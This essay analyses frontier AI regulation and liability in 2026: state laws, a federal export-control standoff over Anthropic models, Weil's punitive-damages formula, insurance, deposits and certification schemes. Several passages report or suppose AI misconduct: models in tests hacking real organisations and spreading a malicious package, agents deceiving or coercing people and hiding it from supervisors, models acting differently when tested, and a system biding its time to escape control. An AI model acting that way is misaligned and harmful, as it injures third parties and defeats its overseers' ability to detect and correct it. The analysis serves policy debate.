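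Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the broader complaint that California has no routine way to check what developers publish, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That is a fair description, but whistleblowers can be a good source because the people who run the tests know whether the company ignored the results. SB 53 protects them from retaliation, while New York's act does not, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. However, New York's act requires large developers to register with the state and lets the Department of Financial Services make and enforce rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining reluctant companies.

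The fines are small. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005 percent of that revenue, while the EU could fine the same company up to 3 percent. A large developer is more likely to worry about publicity, or about a lawyer for injured people presenting the state's findings to a jury.

California's law could also fall behind the technology. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend updates to definitions such as "frontier model" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department cannot make these changes itself, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, the law will not cover them until the legislature amends it.

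### Eighteen days in June

The federal government had meanwhile chosen a voluntary approach. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the full text. The order gives the director of the National Security Agency the job of deciding, with the help of classified tests, which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Officials then had 60 days to design a framework under which developers could:

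- find out whether a model they are building is covered
- give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners"
- choose those partners together with the government

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, pointed out that an important developer might decline to take part in a voluntary scheme. It also noted that the order itself did not define a covered model or provide new money.

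Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Fable was open to the public, while Mythos was for selected organisations. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

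The government and Anthropic disagreed about what had gone wrong. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. By his account, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyberweapon, and Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a much smaller problem. The company said the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and repair the flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any trick.

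On 26 June the Commerce Department let trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). On 30 June it wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos or Fable (letter quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic restored global access to Fable on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

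### Is using a model an export?

The department relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The department's own regulations let it require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Probably neither provision covers ordinary use of a chatbot. When a lawyer in Canada types a question into Fable, she receives an answer, but the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

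The government's best counterargument is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Something valuable does leave the country in that case, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies by comparing the model to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the department's rules do not treat showing the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly because somebody might, with great effort, reconstruct part of the model from them.

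The letter was also much broader than its stated reasons. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is a strange basis for cutting off a Canadian law firm, or Anthropic's own researchers, who might have helped fix the fault.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the government's legal theory plausible on its face. He suggested that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they contained the information needed to build a cyberweapon. But he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess at its basis. The letter restricted the two models as a whole and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

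The Treasury's sanctions powers would probably not have worked better. The Treasury has used them to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the statute that grants them protects "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the same statute does not allow the President to impose tariffs.

After *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to accept the Commerce Department's new reading of "export", and the department's own earlier opinions would count against that reading. But companies may have trouble getting a judge to decide the point, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute they normally use to challenge an agency. They can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but such claims are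 harder to win. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and argued, among other things, that the department had no statutory authority for the letter. A week later the department lifted the controls, which gave it a good argument that the court had nothing left to decide.

This makes export controls attractive to an administration that wants to act quickly. The department did not need to publish a draft rule or take public comments, and the models were offline within hours. The controls were effective for 18 days, though the legal theory behind them may have been wrong.

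### Is the voluntary framework a licence?

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners on the day the department restored access for Mythos's partners. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but limited access at first at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

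The White House finished its framework for evaluating AI models in early August and reviewed it with the leading companies, but had no plans to publish it (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Some of the contents leaked. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework requests testing before release only from American developers of closed models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, which probably means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Models that anyone can download are exempt if an American company made them. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

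Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that all this amounts to licensing in practice. He argues that no single step creates a licence, but that a developer that has watched the government take Anthropic's best models offline will treat the next request as an order. Conner opposes the administration on most things, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made the same argument in June. Conner's later article for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), lists some of what outsiders still don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

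A White House official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for ..." and that companies take part voluntarily. CNBC also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would now need the government's explicit approval for their lists of early partners, according to The Next Web's summary, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Section 3(c) of the order supports the official's account, at least on paper. Just Security, a website on national security law, argued that the President could not have created a permit system by order anyway, and that courts would quickly block one without a statute behind it.

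The June letter to Anthropic explicitly required a licence, so "de facto" is too weak a term for that case. The evidence about OpenAI is less clear. It had been working with the administration on its release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation. If a covered developer refused testing and released its model without consequences, that would settle whether the review is a de facto licence. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem, which suggests that they see it as something like a licence.

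Still, an ordinary licensing system would give companies more protection. A drug company knows the standard it has to meet and can appeal if the regulator turns it down. A developer under the August framework may have neither protection, and if it "volunteers" to delay a model, there is no order for a court to review. Conner gives the example of a president who lets one political party use a new model before an election and keeps it from the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did, because the government does not have to publish its reasons or the list of partners.

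### What Congress might do instead

Anthropic and some of the administration's critics agree that a statute should govern the government's power to restrict models. Anthropic wrote in a statement on the day it lost its models that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. Conner thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Rozenshtein also wants a statute with real standards.

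Congress had several proposals, but none had become law by late November 2026. Conner mentions the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the problem. Representative Lori Trahan was still revising the FRONTIER Act, House bill H.R. 9925, on 19 November. The SAFE AI Act was still only an outline. The Congressional Research Service lists two other proposals: a civil rights bill that would require evaluations of some AI models before release, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that covers transparency and security testing for frontier models.

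*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal, describes a more demanding system. Federal agencies and national laboratories would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels for AI, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as bank examiners do in banks, and companies that hid known risks would face liability.

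The hazard scale is the most useful idea here and the hardest to carry out. A laboratory's biosafety level depends largely on which germ it handles, and scientists know a good deal about how each germ spreads. Nobody knows as much about how a model's test scores relate to the harm it might do. Six months is enough to agree on levels for hacking, because testers can watch a model break into a practice network. It is probably too short for loss of control, because a model may behave differently once it detects that it is being tested.

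The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* opposes all government vetting and favours letting standards develop from experience. It argues that licences would slow innovation and protect the largest developers from newcomers. Dickinson shares the concern about protecting large developers, which is reasonable. But experience is a poor way to learn about the risk of biological weapons, because the lessons might come only after people had been harmed.

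### Disclosure, audits, corrective orders and licences

The government can make developers publish information, send someone to check it, order a company to fix or withdraw a model, or require permission before release. With each successive tool, the government needs to know more, and a mistake usually does more harm.

| Tool | What the government has to know | The likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Whether the company published and reported what the law requires | Trusting a report that leaves out the worst results |
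| Audit | How the company really tests and protects its models | Approving good procedures around a dangerous model |
| Corrective order | That a particular model is dangerous, and what would make it safer | Acting on weak evidence, or too late |
| Licence | Whether a model is safe enough before the public has used it | Holding back safe models, or approving a dangerous one |

Disclosure requires little work from officials because the company does the investigating. But officials learn only what the company chose to investigate, and Ramakrishnan's worry about developers that would rather not know about risks applies to published reports as well as to lawsuits.

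An auditor can ask to see tests that a company left out of its report. The auditor needs access to the model and enough skill to notice what is missing, and few people outside the companies have that skill. Examiners can also become too comfortable. Federal examiners worked inside the largest American banks for years before the 2008 crisis, and the banks still failed or needed rescuing.

To issue a corrective order, officials need good evidence about one model, often within days. In Fable's case, they could have run the disputed request on several other public models. If those models found the same flaws, as Anthropic claimed, withdrawing Fable did little to protect anyone, because attackers could switch to another model. If only Fable found them, the government had a much stronger case. The check would have taken an afternoon. A statute could require the results in writing before an order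 takes effect or, in an emergency, within a few days.

Licensing requires more accurate tests than other forms of oversight do. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and the test catches 90 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. On average, the regulator will stop 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about two thirds of the models it stops will be safe. A stricter test might catch 99 percent of dangerous models but flag 40 percent of safe ones, which would stop 7.6 safe models a year. Whether the stricter test is worth using depends on how much harm the dangerous model would do and how long wrongly flagged models have to wait. A three-week delay for more testing is tolerable, but developers should be able to appeal a refusal.

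The case for requiring permission in advance is strongest for models that people can download, because no later order could withdraw them as Anthropic withdrew Fable. The administration's framework gets this backwards by reviewing closed models and exempting American open ones. Its best defence is that American open models have so far been less capable than the leading closed ones, so their abilities are less surprising. That defence weakens as open developers catch up.

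A licence for downloadable models would also raise a constitutional problem. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence before publishing encryption code online. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the code was speech and the licence an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide. Model weights are harder to call speech than code is, because they are billions of numbers that no human can read, but a developer who wanted to publish them without a licence would still argue that they are speech.

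## Liability and insurance for catastrophes too large to compensate

Gabriel Weil would make developers pay for the risk of releasing a model, including the risk of a catastrophe that no company could afford, rather than have an official decide whether the model is safe enough to release. Developers would pay after a near miss, before any catastrophe happens.

### Strict liability for AI systems

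Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposed punitive damages that "pull forward" the cost of disasters nobody could sue over. Punitive damages are paid on top of compensation and are normally meant to punish and deter. Weil combines them with strict liability and compulsory insurance, and was still presenting all three together in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026).

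American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and would treat frontier AI the same way. He thinks courts consider too little in negligence cases. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, points out that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to judge AI companies just as narrowly.

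SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, would impose a more limited version of strict liability. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The user is innocent, and the victims may be unable to name any precaution the developer skipped. Under the bill, the developer would pay if the same conduct by a human would be a tort and neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended it or could have foreseen it. For torts that depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, the court would presume that the agent had whatever intention the court would infer from a person who behaved that way, unless the developer proved otherwise.

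### What a near miss would cost

Suppose an AI system has a 10 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm, which its developer could pay for, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which nobody could. The expected cost is $10 million for the smaller accident and $100 million for the catastrophe, but ordinary damages make the developer expect to pay only the $10 million.

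Under Weil's proposal, the court collects the other $100 million, on average, through punitive damages for the smaller accident. Since that accident happens only one time in ten, the court has to award $1 billion in punitive damages on top of the $100 million in compensation.

Suppose a $30 million precaution would halve both risks. Under ordinary damages, the developer would not buy it, because its expected liability would fall only from $10 million to $5 million. Under the proposal, expected liability would fall from $110 million to $55 million, so the developer would save more than the precaution costs and would buy it.

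Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive award, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, *C*ₚ is the harm this plaintiff suffered, and *C*ₜ is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected. In the example, *N* and *C*ₚ are each $100 million and *C*ₜ is $10 million. The ratio of *C*ₚ to *C*ₜ is therefore 10, and the award is 10 times *N*, or $1 billion.

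The last ratio adjusts for how closely the accident resembles the catastrophe. *E*ₚ is an elasticity, which is 1 if precautions that halve this kind of accident also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. *E*ₐ is the average across all payable accidents. Suppose half the expected accidents are billing errors, with an elasticity of 0.2, and half are cases in which the system deceives its supervisors, with an elasticity of 1. The average is 0.6, so a $100 million billing error would carry about $330 million in punitive damages, and a $100 million deception case would carry about $1.7 billion.

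Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. Unable to recruit enough volunteers honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If releasing the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion, and Weil would award each of the hundred participants $20 million in punitive damages.

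That total is right only if the trial was certain to go wrong. Weil suggests that courts could estimate *C*ₜ from the harm a system has done, which works for a system that injures a few people every week but not for one that rarely fails. In the first example, courts using this method would set both *C*ₚ and *C*ₜ at $100 million, so the award would be $100 million. Because the accident happens one time in ten, the developer would expect to pay $10 million for a $100 million risk.

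### Can a jury estimate one chance in 100,000?

The $1 billion award depends on a probability that nobody has measured, and AI researchers' estimates of it differ by more than a factor of 100. The award would fall to $100 million if the jury believed an expert who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, and rise to $10 billion if it believed one who put it at one in 10,000.

Weil answers that every policy on catastrophic risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. That is true, but a regulator can often use a rougher estimate than a jury, which has to choose a number. The $30 million precaution is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above about one in 200,000, so an official who thought the chance was between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 could require the precaution without estimating it more precisely.

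Weil also argues that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. But the formula charges for the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before release, and Weil says that evaluators should not raise their estimates just because an accident happened. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he reconciles the two points by saying that the failure can reveal what the developer knew or should have known. The distinction is reasonable, but it is hard for jurors to keep in mind after hearing injured people testify.

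His best reply is that individual verdicts can be wrong as long as they are about right on average, because developers change their behaviour in response to the liability they expect. If half of juries awarded $2 billion and half awarded nothing, the average would be the correct $1 billion. But this works only if the developer can pay the high awards. One with $1 billion to lose would expect to pay only $500 million, so random errors would make liability too weak.

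Weil wants safety researchers to produce better estimates of the probability of catastrophe. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of causing it, and another would estimate the chance that a capable system would do so. If the first chance is 1 percent and the second is 0.1 percent, the probability of catastrophe by that route is one in 100,000. The total across all identified routes is a minimum, since researchers will have missed some. The second kind of test is much harder because the model may detect that it is being tested.

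### The limits on punitive damages

Under existing American law, a jury can usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident will rarely be able to prove. State courts could relax that rule, but Weil prefers a statute, so that developers know what damages they could face before they release a system.

A statute would not remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In 2003 the US Supreme Court threw out a $145 million punitive award to a couple who had been awarded $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be valid. The $1 billion award is ten times the compensation, and the awards in the clinical trial are 200 times. Weil's best precedent is a 1993 case in which the Court upheld $10 million on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done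 far more damage than it did. But in 2007 the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, which would include nearly everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe. Weil could argue that his awards put a price on risk rather than punish an injury.

The awards would also give each trial participant $20 million for a $100,000 injury, which might tempt people to get hurt. That problem is easier to solve, because the developer's incentive does not depend on who receives the money. Indiana, for example, takes 75 percent of most punitive awards. A legislature could go further and replace the award with a civil penalty paid to the state. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but courts have not limited fines to the ratios they apply to punitive damages.

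### Preventing the accident but not the catastrophe

A developer facing $1 billion in punitive damages has a strong reason to prevent the small accidents that trigger them, even by methods that do not reduce the risk of catastrophe. Weil's formula is meant to remove the incentive to use such methods by raising the award when accidents become rarer but the catastrophic risk stays the same. If a precaution halves the frequency of accidents but not the catastrophic risk, *N* stays at $100 million while *C*ₜ falls to $5 million, so the award doubles to $2 billion and the developer's expected punitive damages do not change.

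| What the precaution does | Benefit to society | Saving under ordinary damages | Saving under Weil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves both risks | $55 million | $5 million | $55 million |
| Halves only the payable accident | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Halves only the catastrophe | $50 million | Nothing | $50 million |
| Eliminates only the payable accident | $10 million | $10 million | $110 million |

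The formula gives the developer the right incentive in the first three cases and a badly wrong one in the last. With no accident there is no lawsuit, so the developer saves $110 million while the catastrophe remains as likely as before. Weil concedes this exception, but the incentive also fails when accidents are merely very rare. The award would have to be $10 billion if the chance of an accident were 1 percent, and at 0.1 percent it would rise to $100 billion, which hardly any company could pay.

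Some catastrophes might also come without warning. A system with the goal of escaping human control would be more likely to succeed if it behaved well until it could escape, and a developer that expected this would not expect to pay punitive damages. Weil admits that his proposal works poorly if near misses are unlikely, which he doubts, though he has little evidence either way. The agents that broke out of tests in 2026 show that some systems misbehave early, but the most dangerous ones might not.

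### What insurers could add

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for the risk before any accident, even if it did not believe one would happen. An insurer that accepted the figures in the example would charge at least $110 million for full cover. Once the developer had bought the precaution, the minimum for its next premium would fall to $55 million.

Insurers may not offer enough cover, though. In the interview, Weil says that policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, which would pay for about 1,000 deaths at the value regulators usually assign to a life. His paper had assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He would have courts start with a low limit and treat anything above it as uninsurable, unless the developer showed that it could buy more cover. California and New York also generally forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, on the theory that the wrongdoer should bear the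 punishment. A compulsory insurance law would have to make an exception to that ban for near misses.

Insurance can also make companies less careful because the insurer pays for accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers do more good than harm. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks, make it bear part of each loss, or refuse to cover it. They have also funded safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. But some have charged too little to win customers, and others have encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information.

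Trout finds that insurers have the most to contribute when an accident would be catastrophic and would hurt people who are not the company's customers. Customers can punish a company for a faulty product, but strangers cannot, and managers tend to be overconfident about disasters they have never seen. He recommends a narrow insurance requirement for a few major developers, covering only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally a single specialised insurer would provide the cover, so that developers could not shop around for the least demanding one. He would prefer a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. He would also forbid developers to rely on a "pure captive", an insurer that belongs to the company it insures, because the company would just be promising to pay itself. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this business,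 although it did not fund the research.)

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Berkley's wording would have excluded claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it did not yet plan to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers worry most about correlated claims, since a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of losses on the same day.

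Other insurers have begun to cover AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when a chatbot or other AI tool performs badly. Trout's employer tests AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges cover for them. These products mostly protect businesses that sell or use AI tools against fairly ordinary losses. The largest reported cover for a frontier developer was OpenAI's, at up to $300 million, though one of the Financial Times' sources said the true amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay less than a third of the cost of the near miss in the example.

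### How nuclear power solved the problem, and how far

The United States faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when companies would not build nuclear power stations without protection from ruinous lawsuits. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to buy the private insurance then available, about $60 million. The Act added $500 million of government money and capped the companies' liability at the total.

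The industry has since taken over most of the government's share. A plant's owner now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American reactors must contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability ends there, and Congress decides whether to pay for the rest. Because they share the cost of a large accident, plant owners have a financial interest in one another's safety, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 they set up an organization to inspect one another's plants.

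This arrangement gets money to victims quickly, but it does little to prevent the largest accidents because liability is capped. If a developer with the 1-in-100,000 catastrophic risk could lose at most $16 billion, its expected liability would be $160,000. Halving the risk would save it $80,000, compared with $50 million under Weil's formula.

Weil rejects the nuclear model. He argues that a cap on liability is tolerable for nuclear power because engineers know how to make a reactor safe and regulators can require them to do so, while nobody can write rules that would make a very capable AI system safe. *Catastrophic Liability* is more favourable to the model, and suggests that the promise of a cap could persuade AI companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily. It also argues that AI companies should be liable for misuse of their models, just as a nuclear operator with poor security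 remains liable when an outsider causes the harm.

Removing a cap on liability does not ensure that a company can pay for the damage it causes. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster passed ¥10 trillion, and the government had to keep the plant's operator, TEPCO, in business so that it could pay. Unlimited liability for AI companies would probably lead to a similar government rescue, unless the law collected money from them before a disaster.

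### A deposit before release

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proposes making a developer put money into a catastrophe bond or escrow (an account controlled by an independent custodian) before it releases a very capable system. The developer would forfeit the money if it released the system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. The penalty would therefore not have to wait for a near miss, and the developer could not have already spent the money.

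The argument comes from a model of two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all human intellectual work. The winner's prize is worth *V*, building the system costs *I*, and the chance that it is safe is *π*. If it is unsafe, each rival loses *D*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

first = *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second = −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Being first is better whenever *V* is more than *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. If *I* is $10 billion, *π* is 90 percent and *D* is $1 trillion, the race begins once the prize is worth about $11 billion. When both rivals' losses are counted, releasing the system is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds $233 billion.

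A deposit applies only to the developer that releases first, so it does not cancel out. In Tan's formula, a $50 billion deposit raises the threshold from $11 billion to about $17 billion. But the formula multiplies the deposit by the 10 percent chance that the system is unsafe, although a developer without a certificate would be certain to lose it. Correcting this raises the threshold to about $67 billion. A deposit therefore deters more than the formula implies, but it still leaves a large gap. By his formula, closing the gap would take a deposit of 2*D*, or $2 trillion, which Tan accepts is impossible. He thinks deposits are most useful against disasters that society would survive. He would also have the winner share its prize, so that coming second is less frightening.

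Tan predicts that small disasters will not slow the race, because the prize for winning remains as large. That would weaken Weil's argument, although a near miss that costs a company $1 billion in damages changes its payoffs more than one that only causes alarm. Like *Racing to the Precipice*, Tan's model assumes a single winner. If the prize were divided, a company that waited would give up less, and a smaller deposit might be enough.

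Under a deposit scheme, someone must still decide which systems are safe enough to certify, which is the hardest part of licensing. The scheme also lets developers pay to release uncertified systems instead of banning their release, and the most confident developer may choose to pay.

### Protection for developers who accept private oversight

Dean Ball would reduce developers' liability by shielding certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A government commission would license the certifiers, which would audit each developer every year. Developers would still be liable for recklessness, deceit and gross negligence, and for a model that escapes from their own systems.

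Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity networks. If a fraudster rings a thousand people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. The comparison with electricity is imperfect because a developer can train a model to refuse a request for malware, whereas a power company cannot keep its current from running a burglar's drill. Ball also thinks lawsuits are a wasteful way to help victims, who receive only about half of what defendants pay, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

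Private certifiers might compete by being lenient. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer it certified loses its protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would avoid a lax certifier, because an accident caused by another of the certifier's customers could end that protection. The commission might hesitate to use such a drastic power, particularly if most of the industry relied on one certifier.

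California considered a milder version. Under the bill described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The presumption would have changed less than it seems to, because victims in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, and it would be irrelevant under strict liability. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that by October 2025 Fathom was already planning to change the type of legal protection.

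By January 2026, the bill summary in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included the presumption. The state's Chamber of Commerce and its main association of plaintiffs' lawyers both opposed the bill. TechNet, a technology lobby, complained that the bill now lacked clear incentives to take part. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes a voluntary system of independent assessments, starting on 1 January, and mentions no protection from lawsuits. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws.

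Developers may still want certificates to win customers. According to Citizen Portal, a witness at a hearing on a similar bill in Ohio said that schools and health-care buyers might prefer certified products. The Ohio draft also includes the presumption of reasonable care. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea (Fathom, 2026), and Connecticut's legislature has passed a pilot programme.

The boldest proposal for protection was Illinois's SB 3444, under which a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes Wired's report that OpenAI supported the bill, and that critical harms meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. Ball had suggested the reverse as one option, with full protection only for smaller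 harms, such as property damage below $500 million. His version makes more sense, because a developer with billions of dollars could pay for a $2 billion accident, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to prevent one.

Anthropic supported a rival bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for certain harms to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). The law includes rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication. Insurers could use the audit reports to set premiums if the reports are detailed enough to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

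## Where the regimes overlap and conflict

Between January and July 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Victims, prosecutors and regulators on two continents could have a legal interest in these incidents. Authorities have decided very little so far, though lawyers have written a good deal of analysis.

### What happened in the tests

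Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents the company disclosed on 30 July. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environments, built by an outside company called Irregular, were mistakenly connected to the internet. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public products because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

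One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. A third broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

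In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but in September it concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and had shown "recklessness". A court would ask how careful the company, rather than the models, had been.

### Who could sue

The hacked organisations have the most obvious claims. In a negligence case, they could cite Anthropic's own list of measures that might have prevented the break-ins, such as checking for internet connections before the tests and monitoring the logs during them. Anthropic also says its earlier safety reports described milder forms of the same behaviour, which would help a plaintiff argue that the harm was foreseeable. Lawyers cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say that argument gets easier as break-ins become more common. OpenAI alone has notified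 100 outside organisations about misbehaving models. The victims could also sue Irregular, and Anthropic and Irregular might blame each other.

A negligence claim could still fail, because American courts usually refuse compensation for purely financial loss. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak forced nearby residents to leave. A company that spent $50,000 checking its servers might lose for the same reason, unless it could show that deleted data counts as damaged property.

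Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to the law. Courts would compensate economic injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer, and the victim of such behaviour could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

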